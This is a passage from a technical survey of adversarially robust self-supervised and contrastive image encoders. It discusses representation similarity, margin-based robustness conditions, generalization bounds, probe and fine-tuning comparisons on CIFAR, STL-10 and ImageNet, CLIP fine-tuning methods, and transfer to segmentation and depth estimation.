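Pre-training with newer contrastive methods can also improve robustness modestly. Luo and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned whole networks with all of CIFAR-10's labels. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.96% for their supervised baseline, 49.46% after pre-training with ACL and 50.54% after pre-training with DynACL. Pre-training with RoCL lowered it to 45.02%, so robust pre-training does not always help when plenty of labels are available for fine-tuning.

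### Similar representations, unequal robustness

If label-free and supervised training can reach similar robust accuracy, they may also learn similar representations. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) examines this by comparing the layers of ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with contrastive, supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised learning. It uses *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures whether two layers represent the same images as similar. CKA ignores rotations and changes of scale, so it can compare networks whose individual coordinates don't correspond.

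Without adversarial training, the three kinds of network resembled each other only in their early layers. Within each network, attacked images also had very different representations from clean ones, especially near the output. Adversarial training made the three networks much more alike and brought the representations of clean and attacked images close together. Training against larger perturbations brought them closer still. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks towards a "universal set" of representations, whatever their training objective.

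That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which covers one architecture and two closely related datasets. CKA is also most sensitive to the directions in which representations vary most, and an attacker can exploit directions that barely affect the CKA score.

With a frozen encoder, the contrastive network was still less robust than the supervised and supervised contrastive networks, and its representations of clean and attacked inputs differed more in the middle layers. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels reduced that difference and made the contrastive network the most robust of the three. The same fine-tuning barely changed the other two networks, which had already trained with labels. The frozen contrastive encoder may have been less robust partly because Ghofrani and colleagues trained for only 200 passes through the data, while RoCL and ACL used 1,000.

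## Is invariance to perturbations enough for robust classification?

In Ghofrani and colleagues' study, adversarial training made the encoders more alike, but the classifiers built on them still differed in robustness. An encoder's invariance guarantees a stable label only if the classifier's margin is larger than any change an attacker can cause in the representation, and that margin depends on the task as well as the encoder.

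### How far a representation can safely move

A linear probe gives each class k a score s_k(x) = w_k·f(x) + b_k, where w_k is a vector of weights and b_k is a constant. It then chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose it chooses class y for a clean image. A perturbation δ changes y's lead over a rival class j by

$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The lead can therefore shrink by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the distance the representation moves, and y stays ahead of every rival if

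$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\;<\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{s_y(x)-s_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove this condition in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. The right-hand side of the condition is the margin of the image.

For example, suppose a probe scores "aeroplane" 0.6 higher than "bird" for some photograph, and the norm of the difference between their weight vectors is 2. "Bird" can't overtake "aeroplane" unless the representation moves by more than 0.6/2 = 0.3, so an attack that moves it by at most 0.25 can't make "bird" win. But a class that scores lower than "bird" may need a smaller movement to overtake "aeroplane". If "ship" trails "aeroplane" by 0.9 and the norm of the difference between their weight vectors is 4, a movement of 0.9/4 = 0.225 can close the gap. The margin is then 0.225, and the same attack might succeed.

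Larger scores alone do not make a probe's labels harder to change. Multiplying all the weights and constants by ten would make the probe look much more confident, but the gap would grow from 0.6 to 6 and the norm from 2 to 20, leaving the tolerance at 0.3.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores the direction of the movement. Only the component of the movement along w_y − w_j affects the lead. If the representation moves by 0.5 at an angle of 60 degrees to the most harmful direction, the harmful component is 0.25, and "bird" still scores below the correct class.

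To find out how much this matters, Nern and colleagues trained ordinary probes on encoders that others had adversarially trained with labels. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a probe for CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of test images met the condition, but the probe classified 42.2% correctly under attack. In their most favourable case, an ImageNet encoder with a probe for photographs of natural and city scenes, the figures were 56.2% and 85.3%. Every image that met the condition kept its label. But an attack can only find a lower limit on how far the representation could move, so meeting the condition in such a test doesn't prove robustness.

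This looseness fits Kowalczuk and colleagues' finding that an attack on the representation did much less damage than an attack on the classifier.

### Recognising an image is a different task from classifying it

The constant encoder discussed earlier is perfectly invariant, but with ten equally common classes, any probe built on it classifies only 10% of images correctly, with or without an attack.

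Contrastive training rules out that encoder. But even an encoder that can tell images apart under attack does not ensure a robust classifier, because the classes may be badly arranged. Suppose four images have representations at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle, and an attacker can rotate each representation by at most 10 degrees. An attacked image stays within 10 degrees of its own clean representation and at least 80 degrees from any other, so instance discrimination is easy. But if the images at 0 and 180 degrees are aeroplanes and the other two are birds, no straight line separates the classes, and a linear probe gets at most three of the four right even without an attack.

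A robust training loss also doesn't guarantee a robust probe, because contrastive training applies its loss to the projector's output, while the probe uses the encoder's representation. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, a and b, and the projector passes on only a. An attack that changes only b then doesn't raise the loss. If b is 1 for aeroplanes and −1 for birds, a probe will naturally use b. With scores of b for "aeroplane" and −b for "bird", the margin is 1, while an attack that flips the sign of b moves the representation by 2. The probe would misclassify every attacked image, even though the encoder would pass every robustness test applied to its training loss.

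Real projectors can also discard changes in the representation. In the narrowest BYORL network that Gowal and colleagues trained, the encoder outputs 2,048 numbers and the projector reduces them to 256. For any given image, small movements of the representation in at least 1,792 independent directions therefore have almost no effect on the projector's output. Whether an attacker can push the representation in those directions depends on the encoder. The risk seems smaller in practice than in the two-coordinate example, since RoCL and BYORL encoders keep much of their robustness without the projector.

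Robust classification does not require robust instance discrimination either. Suppose one aeroplane's representation points at 0 degrees, another aeroplane's points at 40 degrees, and the boundary with the nearest other class is at 110 degrees. An attack that turns the first representation to 40 degrees makes the two aeroplanes indistinguishable. Under the contrastive loss, this is a complete failure, but the label is still "aeroplane" because the representation is still 70 degrees from the boundary. An encoder that confused aeroplanes only with other aeroplanes would therefore be excellent for classification, even though it would be poor at finding a particular photograph.

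### From a robust contrastive loss to a robust classifier

These examples show that robust contrastive training can fail to produce a robust classifier. Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, identify conditions under which it succeeds. They extend an earlier theory of ordinary contrastive learning. That theory assumes that the data come from *latent classes*, which are categories such as "aeroplane" that exist even when the images are unlabelled.

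In this theory, a positive pair x and x⁺ consists of two images drawn independently from the same latent class. The negative x⁻ comes from a class chosen at random, which may happen to be the same one. The adversarial contrastive loss with one negative is

$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta)\cdot(f(x^+)-f(x^-))\big)\Big]$$

Here ℓ is a convex loss that is small when its argument is large and positive, such as the logistic loss ℓ(v) = log₂(1 + e^(−v)). The logistic loss equals 1 when the attacked image is equally similar to the positive and the negative (v = 0), and exceeds 1 when the negative is more similar.

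The theorem concerns a simple probe, the *averaged classifier*. Its weight vector for each class c is the class's average representation, μ_c, so the score for class c is μ_c·f(x). Each task is to distinguish two different classes chosen at random. Let τ be the *collision probability*, the chance that two classes drawn independently are the same. This τ is not the temperature in SimCLR's loss. For ten equally common classes, τ is 10 × (1/10)² = 0.1.

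Let f̂ be the encoder that minimises the adversarial contrastive loss on n training examples, and let f be any encoder of the same design, including f̂ itself. Zou and Liu prove that, with high probability,

$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{best}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\tilde L_{\mathrm{avg}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(f)-\tau\,\ell(0)}{1-\tau}+\frac{A_n}{1-\tau}$$

L̃_avg is the loss of the averaged classifier under attack, averaged over tasks. L̃_best is the same loss for the linear probe that withstands the attack best. The sampling term A_n accounts for the difference between the loss on the training examples and on new data.

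Because ℓ is convex, replacing x⁺ and x⁻ with the averages of their classes cannot raise the expected loss. After the replacement, the loss equals the averaged classifier's loss under attack if the two classes differ, and ℓ(0) if they are the same, since the averages then cancel. The contrastive loss is therefore at least (1 − τ) times the averaged classifier's loss plus τℓ(0), and rearranging this gives the bound without its sampling term.

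With ten equal classes and an adversarial contrastive loss of 0.3, the bound is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.22, plus the sampling term. Ignoring that term, the averaged classifier would be wrong under attack at most 22% of the time on a typical two-class task, since every wrong answer has a logistic loss of at least 1. The constant encoder has a contrastive loss of 1, so its bound is (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1, which is no better than the loss of a classifier that gives both classes the same score.

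### How far the assumptions hold

The least realistic assumption is that positive pairs are independent images of the same class. SimCLR and its adversarial versions use two altered copies of one photograph, which share the same sky, lighting and aeroplane. An encoder can match such copies by recognising the photograph, without learning what aeroplanes have in common. In the circle example, the contrastive loss would be low with altered copies but not with independent pairs from the same class, because the representations in half of the aeroplane pairs would point in opposite directions. The overlap theory described earlier relies on a weaker assumption, but covers only clean images.

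The theorem also assumes that the contrastive loss and the probe use the same vector, with no projector between them. It would therefore cover a classifier that used the projector's output, but it doesn't rule out the failure in which a probe relies on a coordinate that the projector ignores.

The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier and the best probe an engineer could choose with the attack in mind. A probe trained in the usual way on clean images may have different weights, including weights on coordinates that an attacker can easily move.

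The bound is much weaker for tasks with more classes. For several negatives, Zou and Liu start with tasks made from randomly drawn classes that may repeat, then divide the loss by the probability that all the drawn classes are different. With nine negatives and ten equally common classes, that probability is 9!/9⁹, or about 0.0009. Dividing by it multiplies the loss by more than 1,000, so the bound is uninformative for an ordinary ten-class task unless the loss is tiny. RoCL uses far more negatives, 1,022 for each view.

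The sampling term is probably too large to be useful for modern networks. For a fully connected network, it grows with

$$K\sqrt{\frac{d\,P}{n}}$$

where d is the number of layers, P is the number of weights and K contains the product of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices. With 18 layers, 11 million weights and 50,000 training examples, roughly the figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the square root alone is about 63. A classifier that guesses has a loss of 1. The formula omits a constant factor, so 63 isn't an exact value, but K would have to be very small to make the bound informative. Zou and Liu acknowledge that such bounds become vacuous if nothing limits the size of the weights.

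Their experiments test advice drawn from the theory, not the bound. They used a network with only three layers and perturbations of up to 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.6 and 5.1 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Penalising large weights raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD from 67.67% to at most 69.25% at the 0.01 limit. Comparing each image with the average of several images from its class also helped. The theory predicts this because such an average lies closer to μ_c. Without labels, though, it is hard to know which images to average.

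The theorem is still useful as an explanation because it shows that an adversarial contrastive loss can control a classifier's robustness when positives represent whole classes, and it identifies what is missing when they represent single photographs.

### Bounds that measure stability directly

Another approach avoids latent classes by comparing a classifier's loss under attack with its loss on clean images. Nern and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for any fixed encoder with a linear probe. With the usual cross-entropy loss, it is

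$$\tilde L-L\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|w_k\|_2\;\cdot\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2\;+\;\text{sampling term}$$

L̃ is the loss under attack and L is the clean loss. The sum measures how far an attack moves the representation on average. The sampling term is small because the network is already fixed when the user draws the n images. With 10,000 new images, it is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss at 95% confidence.

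The rest of the bound is loose. For the CIFAR-100 encoder with a CIFAR-10 probe, the largest weight vector had a norm of 4.4 and the average movement was 0.98. The attack could therefore add at most 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6 to the loss, but it added only 0.74.

The bound is also a reason to keep the probe's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the largest norm fell to 2.1 and the loss added by the attack fell to 0.46. They take this as support for regularising the probe. However, shrinking all the weights by the same factor brings the scores closer together, which usually reduces the added loss without changing any predicted labels. A smaller added loss is therefore weak evidence that the attack changes fewer labels.

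*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* derives a related bound for an encoder that produces a probability distribution q(z|x), as a VAE's does. If a classifier's loss never exceeds M, then

$$\tilde L\;\le\;L+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z|x+\delta)\big)\Big]}$$

The last term needs no labels and applies to every task on the same images, so a developer can reduce it during pre-training. With M = 3 and an average worst-case divergence of 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.3 to the loss. Once the divergence reaches 2, the term is at least M and the bound is uninformative. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the divergence is 2 when the attack moves the mean by 2σ.

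Measuring stability by divergence also solves the scale problem of ordinary distance. With a probabilistic encoder, halving every number in the representation also halves σ, so the divergence doesn't change. Increasing σ alone would reduce the divergence, but noisier representations make the classes harder to tell apart, which raises the clean loss L.

The limit M also restricts how confident the classifier can be. One way to enforce the limit is to mix the classifier's output with a small fixed probability for every class. For M = 3, each class needs a probability of at least about 0.05, so with ten classes the classifier can't assign any class more than about 0.55. With 100 classes, M = 3 is impossible because the minimum probabilities would add up to about 5. M then has to be more than 4.6, which weakens the bound.

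Adding this divergence to SimCLR's loss worked somewhat better than RoCL. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD was 42.56% versus RoCL's 40.27% at 8/255, and 14.29% versus 9.55% at 16/255. Clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. The new method also used attacked views as extra positives and trained for 2,000 epochs, so the divergence term may not account for the whole improvement. There are no AutoAttack results alongside these figures, which matters because RoCL did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD.

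Tran and colleagues return to latent classes and positives from the same class, but they separate the clean contrastive loss from the effect of the attack. Their main bound has the form

$$\tilde L\;\le\;\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{con}}+A}\;\Big(1+\sqrt{\max_a D(q_a,q)}\Big)$$

L̃ is the average square root of the classifier's cross-entropy loss under attack, L_con is the contrastive loss on clean images, and A depends on the number of negatives and their weight in the loss. D is a divergence between q, the distribution of all clean representations, and q_a, the distribution of all representations after an attack a. If the worst attack gives a divergence of 1, the second factor is 2. Tran and colleagues conclude that reducing the clean contrastive loss should improve robustness as well as clean accuracy.

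A divergence between whole distributions can be zero even when an attack makes every label wrong. This happens if aeroplanes and birds are equally common and an attack gives every aeroplane the representation of a bird and every bird the representation of an aeroplane, because the overall distribution doesn't change. The bound uses the largest divergence over all attacks, which would be above zero, but multiplies it by a clean loss that could be close to zero. The bound therefore seems to need an extra assumption that attacked images keep representations typical of their own class, which is close to what it is meant to establish. The other two bounds don't have this problem because they compare each image with its own attacked copy.

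All four bounds need evidence that the encoder separates the classes. For Nern and colleagues' bound and the task-agnostic bound, that evidence is the classifier's clean loss, which the user can measure once labels are available. For the two contrastive bounds, it is the training loss, which indicates class separation only if positive pairs represent classes.

### Robust encoders and robust probes

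Theory leaves open whether a probe needs its own adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues tested this by training two probes on each of two frozen encoders for CIFAR-10, including the BYOL and BYORL probes compared at the start. They used a strong combination of attacks similar to AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 limit of 128/255.

| Encoder | Probe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (BYORL) | Adversarially trained | 93.01% | 77.61% |
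| Robust (BYORL) | Ordinary | 93.19% | 77.09% |
| Ordinary (BYOL) | Adversarially trained | 91.23% | 0.05% |
| Ordinary (BYOL) | Ordinary | 94.76% | 0.00% |

Almost all the robustness comes from the encoder. Replacing the ordinary encoder with the robust one raises robust accuracy by about 77 points, while adversarially training the probe adds at most half a point. The extra unlabelled images used to train the BYORL encoder can't explain such a large difference, because BYORL was also robust without them.

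The adversarially trained probe on the BYOL encoder failed under attack. Adversarial training can move a probe's weights away from coordinates that an attacker can easily change. It evidently pushed this probe's weights in that direction, because the probe's clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than the ordinary probe's. But training produced no combination of coordinates that both separated the classes and withstood the attack. In the margin condition, training a probe can change its weight vectors but can't reduce how far the representation moves.

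The pattern is similar for ℓ∞ attacks, although the choice of probe matters a little more. On the BYORL encoder trained for perturbations of up to 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.75% with an adversarially trained probe and 50.94% with an ordinary one. On ImageNet at 4/255, the figures were 45.44% and 43.83% with all the labels. With 1% of the labels, the ordinary probe did slightly better, at 31.99% compared with 31.57%.

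Gowal and colleagues point out that theory does not guarantee such good results for ordinary probes. An encoder may be stable in most directions but unstable in a few that are useful for the task. An ordinary probe is trained on clean images, where those few directions help, so nothing in its training discourages it from using them.

RoCL's results suggest that its encoder has more of these unstable but useful directions. Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a probe on attacked images, a method they call *robust linear evaluation*. The results on CIFAR-10 under PGD were as follows:

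| RoCL encoder | Probe | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 83.71% | 40.27% | 9.55% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained | 80.43% | 47.69% | 15.53% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 85.99% | 43.56% | 11.38% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained | 80.79% | 45.33% | 16.85% |

The 7.4-point gain for the ResNet-18 puts RoCL ahead of the supervised adversarially trained network in the same comparison, which had a robust accuracy of 44.50%. The encoder must therefore contain stable class information that the ordinary probe does not use. For the ResNet-50, the gain at 8/255 is only 1.8 points and clean accuracy falls by 5.2 points, a much less attractive trade-off.

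BYORL's longer attacks during training may explain why its ordinary probes do so well. BYORL used 40-step attacks, while RoCL used seven-step ones, and a more thorough search should leave fewer unstable directions for a probe to use. This is only a guess, because the two methods also differ in their losses and networks, and because Kim and colleagues tested RoCL's probes only with PGD. An adversarially trained probe might score better under PGD partly because it has learned to resist that particular attack.

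Whichever explanation is right, an adversarially trained probe is worth trying when an encoder is already fairly robust. Training the probe doesn't change the encoder's weights, so other tasks can keep using the encoder. But it requires labels, and each attack must still be run through the whole encoder.

### When the label depends on a small change

For some tasks, an encoder should not be invariant to small perturbations. Suppose the task is to detect a faint watermark that changes each pixel value by four brightness steps. An encoder that is invariant to changes of up to eight steps gives a marked photograph and its unmarked original nearly the same representation. A probe on this encoder can do little better than guess, even on images with no adversarial perturbation, because the encoder has discarded the watermark.

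An ordinary encoder might support high clean accuracy at detecting the watermark, but no encoder can support robust accuracy above 50% if half the images are marked copies of the other half. An attacker who can change each value by eight steps can add or remove the watermark. A classifier that labels an unmarked photograph correctly under every permitted attack must therefore also label the marked copy "unmarked", which is wrong. So it can be right under attack on at most one image of each pair.

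Clean accuracy can also suffer when two images of different classes are between ε and 2ε apart. An attacker can then turn either one into the image halfway between them. A classifier could still label both clean images correctly, but a fully invariant encoder has to give them the same representation. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* uses this case to explain why pushing the worst-case divergence too low can reduce clean accuracy.

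This is seldom a problem for everyday objects, since no change of eight brightness steps makes an aeroplane look like a bird to a person. Tasks that depend on faint evidence, such as detecting subtle edits to a photograph or slight changes in a medical scan, may be closer to the watermark example. The right perturbation limit for an encoder therefore depends on the labels its users will want to predict, but a developer training a general-purpose encoder has to set the limit before knowing those labels.

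## Does a robust encoder stay robust on other tasks?

An encoder trained to withstand attacks on one set of images may be less stable on others, so an attacker may be able to move the representations of new images further. A new task's labels may also leave the classifier with smaller margins. Under the margin condition, either change can make the classifier vulnerable to attack.

### New images and new classes

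Gowal and colleagues trained BYORL encoders on CIFAR-10 and then tested them on STL-10 and CIFAR-100. They froze each encoder and adversarially trained only a linear probe on labelled images from the new dataset. At the ℓ2 limit of 128/255, robust accuracy was 57.88% on STL-10 and 28.24% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.61% on CIFAR-10.

STL-10 is easier than CIFAR-100 because nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, none of them from CIFAR-10.

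Much of the drop on CIFAR-100 would have happened without any attack. Clean accuracy was 93.01% on CIFAR-10, 76.49% on STL-10 and 48.34% on CIFAR-100, and the attack lowered accuracy by 15, 19 and 20 percentage points. But as a share of the images the probe had classified correctly, the loss grew from 17% to 24% and then 42%. The encoder may be less stable on CIFAR-100 images, or margins may just be smaller when 100 unfamiliar classes share the same representation, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

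The encoder had probably also trained on images from outside CIFAR-10. The 77.61% figure comes from an encoder trained with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, and the transfer results seem to come from the same encoder. The extra images came from the collection that supplied both CIFAR datasets, so the encoder may already have trained on images similar to those in CIFAR-100.

Ordinary probes did almost as well as adversarially trained ones, scoring 57.66% on STL-10 and 27.17% on CIFAR-100. A user with a new dataset could therefore get most of the available robustness without running any attacks.

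Gowal and colleagues also compared BYORL with an encoder taken from a network trained adversarially on class labels, using pseudo-labels where true labels were missing. The table shows robust accuracy for probes trained on 1%, 10% or all of the new dataset's labels.

| Encoder and limit | STL-10, 1% | STL-10, 10% | STL-10, all | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 10% | CIFAR-100, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
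| BYORL, ℓ2 128/255 | 33.85% | 53.23% | 57.88% | 10.09% | 22.51% | 28.24% |
| Label-trained, ℓ2 128/255 | 37.71% | 42.16% | 53.23% | 3.68% | 10.80% | 14.43% |
| BYORL, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 24.18% | 36.30% | 37.28% | 5.28% | 10.12% | 14.82% |
| Label-trained, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 23.47% | 36.52% | 37.79% | 2.18% | 4.88% | 7.21% |

On CIFAR-100, the label-free encoder is at least twice as good in every column except one, where it is just under twice as good. On STL-10, the two encoders tie under ℓ∞ attacks and split the ℓ2 results. This makes sense because a network trained to distinguish ten classes can discard whatever doesn't help with those ten, and STL-10 has nearly the same ten classes. Gowal and colleagues note that robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is still well below what training directly on CIFAR-100 achieves.

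### How adaptation can lose robustness

A frozen encoder keeps its stability, but many users fine-tune the whole network. Fan, Liu and colleagues left ordinary full fine-tuning out of their experiments in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* because they considered it unable to preserve robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss only on clean images, so it rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including the fragile ones that pre-training had trained the encoder to ignore.

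Three ways to adapt a robust encoder are an ordinary probe, an adversarially trained probe and *full adversarial fine-tuning*. The last updates every weight on labeled adversarial images and produces a separate copy of the encoder for each task.

The table compares the three on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Pre-training | Ordinary probe | Adversarial probe | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
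|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.77% / 44.40% | 79.06% / 46.75% | 79.86% / 49.89% |
| RoCL | 79.90% / 39.54% | 77.33% / 43.11% | 81.01% / 51.35% |
| ACL | 77.88% / 42.87% | 77.71% / 45.40% | 82.19% / 52.82% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% / 50.45% | 79.39% / 52.01% | 83.62% / 52.77% |

With an ordinary probe, the encoders' robust accuracy varies by 11 points. After full adversarial fine-tuning it varies by only three, and the supervised encoder comes last. This fine-tuning supplies much of the robustness itself, so a good score afterwards is weak evidence that the original encoder was robust.

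Fan and colleagues designed their own method, AdvCL, for ordinary probes, and it gains the least from anything stronger. Its lead is much smaller under AutoAttack, where an ordinary probe kept 42.57% accuracy on AdvCL's encoder and 42.22% on the supervised one. Full adversarial fine-tuning raised these figures to 49.77% and 46.19%.

### What AdvCL adds

AdvCL compares four views of each image x, including the usual two random alterations, v and v′, and a perturbed copy of the whole image, x + δ. Earlier methods perturbed the altered crops, although attackers at test time perturb whole images.

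The fourth view, x_h, contains only the image's high frequencies. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and AdvCL removes the coarse ones, which lie within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, leaving mostly edges and texture. Fan and colleagues chose this view because other researchers had found that high frequencies help networks generalise and that attackers concentrate on them.

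The method also needs pseudo-labels, which it makes by clustering, as DynACL++ does. An existing encoder supplies the representations, k-means clustering sorts them into K groups, and the group number k serves as the image's label. The full loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{4}\big(v,\,v',\,x+\delta,\,x_h\big)\;+\;\lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(c(f(x+\delta')),\,k\big)$$

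L₄ is a contrastive loss in which each view has the other three as positives. CE is the cross-entropy loss of a small classifier c that predicts the group from an attacked image, and λ sets its weight. Fan and colleagues average CE over groupings with K = 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500, so they don't have to guess the number of real classes.

The pseudo-labels are meant to supply class structure, which training an encoder to tell images apart doesn't guarantee. Without them, accuracy under PGD fell from 50.45% to 48.89%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.85% to 77.73%.

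Perturbing the whole image mattered far more. Versions that perturbed the altered crops had 42.12% to 43.51% accuracy under PGD, while adding the perturbed whole image as a third view gave 50.19%. The high-frequency view then added only 0.26 points, although the paper presents it as one of its two main ideas. These results fit Luo and colleagues' finding that training on heavily altered images prepares an encoder poorly for attacks on ordinary ones.

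Fan and colleagues took their pseudo-labels from an encoder trained on ImageNet, and the value of that outside data is disputed. In their own test with ten clusters, an encoder trained only on CIFAR-10 did almost exactly as well (50.10% against 50.12%). Luo and colleagues made a similar change and found a drop of about five points. Their result deserves more weight because they used AutoAttack, whereas Fan and colleagues used PGD, which overstates AdvCL's robustness by about eight points.

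### Moving between datasets

Fan and colleagues also adapted encoders from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to STL-10. This table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Pre-training | From CIFAR-10, ordinary probe | From CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | From CIFAR-100, ordinary probe | From CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 54.70% / 22.26% | 62.78% / 33.10% | 51.11% / 19.54% | 55.85% / 29.18% |
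| RoCL | 54.56% / 18.65% | 61.75% / 29.40% | 47.86% / 12.39% | 57.83% / 27.55% |
| ACL | 55.81% / 25.29% | 62.65% / 32.50% | 45.91% / 21.75% | 57.16% / 28.68% |
| AdvCL | 63.73% / 25.74% | 63.52% / 34.70% | 50.71% / 20.86% | 61.56% / 30.51% |

ACL's encoder was about three points less robust than the supervised one on CIFAR-10 but three points more robust on STL-10. Gowal and colleagues' ℓ∞ results are similar. With plenty of labels, BYORL was a few points less robust than label-based adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but its encoder gave about twice the robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. RoCL is an exception, since its robust accuracy is lower than the supervised encoder's in every column.

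After transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, AdvCL's clean accuracy is 63.73%, about eight points above ACL's. This advantage is harder to interpret because AdvCL's pseudo-labels came from an encoder trained on ImageNet, and STL-10's photographs also come from ImageNet.

Every ordinary probe in the table loses more than half its clean accuracy under attack. Full adversarial fine-tuning recovers 7 to 15 points, a substantial benefit for a user who can do it for each task.

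### Keeping a large encoder's representations in place

Users of an encoder such as CLIP often have complete systems built around it, so even a new probe may be inconvenient. FARE, the label-free fine-tuning method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), tries to make the encoder robust without disturbing those systems. With f₀ as the frozen original encoder and f as the copy that training changes, its goal is

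$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2\Big]$$

In other words, no permitted perturbation should take the new encoder's output far from the original's clean output.

This loss keeps both the clean and attacked representations near the original encoder's clean representation, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted perturbations. Suppose the largest distance from that original representation is 0.2 for some photograph. Any classifier built for the original encoder, with a margin above 0.2 on that photograph, then gives the same label with the new encoder without retraining, whether or not the photograph is attacked. The new encoder's clean and attacked outputs are at most 0.4 apart, since each lies within 0.2 of the same point.

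TeCoA, the main alternative, uses text as supervision. CLIP also has a text encoder, which turns a caption for each class k into a vector t_k. TeCoA perturbs an image of class y to raise the following loss, then trains the image encoder to lower it:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),t_y)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),t_k)/\tau)}$$

This is supervised adversarial training with captions in place of a classifier's weights. It suits *zero-shot classification*, in which CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the image, without labelled examples of the new task.

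The two losses preserve different information. Suppose the caption for a photograph of two dogs is "a photo of a dog". TeCoA's loss might not rise if the representation stops recording the number of dogs, but a language model that answers questions about the photograph may need that number. FARE's loss would rise, because the original representation recorded it. But TeCoA allows the encoder to stop using fragile patterns that the original encoder used, while FARE requires it to reproduce their effect on clean images.

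FARE's guarantee for existing systems depends on how small a distance it achieves. The inner search can miss the worst perturbation, and training on one collection of images doesn't bound the distance on others. The guarantee also covers only systems that use the encoder's final output, and systems for tasks other than classification often don't.

### Segmentation and depth

Kowalczuk and colleagues asked whether stable representations protect tasks other than classification. They froze the DINO encoder they had fine-tuned on ImageNet images with DeACL's loss, then trained one linear layer for each task. *Segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel, and *depth estimation* predicts each pixel's distance from the camera.

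They attacked each system in two ways, both at 8/255 with 20 steps. As in their CIFAR-10 test, the embedding attack targets only the representation, while the task attack targets the loss of the complete system. For segmentation, the task attack was SegPGD, which at first focuses on pixels the system still classifies correctly, then gradually gives misclassified pixels equal weight so that they stay misclassified.

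Each cell in the table gives the original DINO encoder's result, then the fine-tuned encoder's. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect. Depth scores measure error, so lower is better.

| Task | Clean | Embedding attack | Task attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
| CIFAR-100 classification | 76% → 72% | 0% → 55% | 0% → 3% |
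| STL-10 classification | 98% → 97% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 23% |
| ADE20k segmentation | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| CityScapes segmentation | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.31 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| PASCAL VOC segmentation | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.06 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| NYU depth estimation | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Fine-tuning protected every task against the embedding attack but almost none against the task attack. The only clear exception was STL-10, with 23% robust accuracy. That robustness didn't carry over to segmentation, where the same encoder scored at most 0.03. Fine-tuning also made every clean result worse, and it cut the CityScapes score by a fifth.

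Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on the fine-tuning images matching those in the task. STL-10 is a subset of ImageNet, which would explain why it did best. Longer fine-tuning didn't help the other tasks. Nearly all the improvement against the embedding attack came in the first ten of 100 passes through the data, and results under task attacks barely changed.

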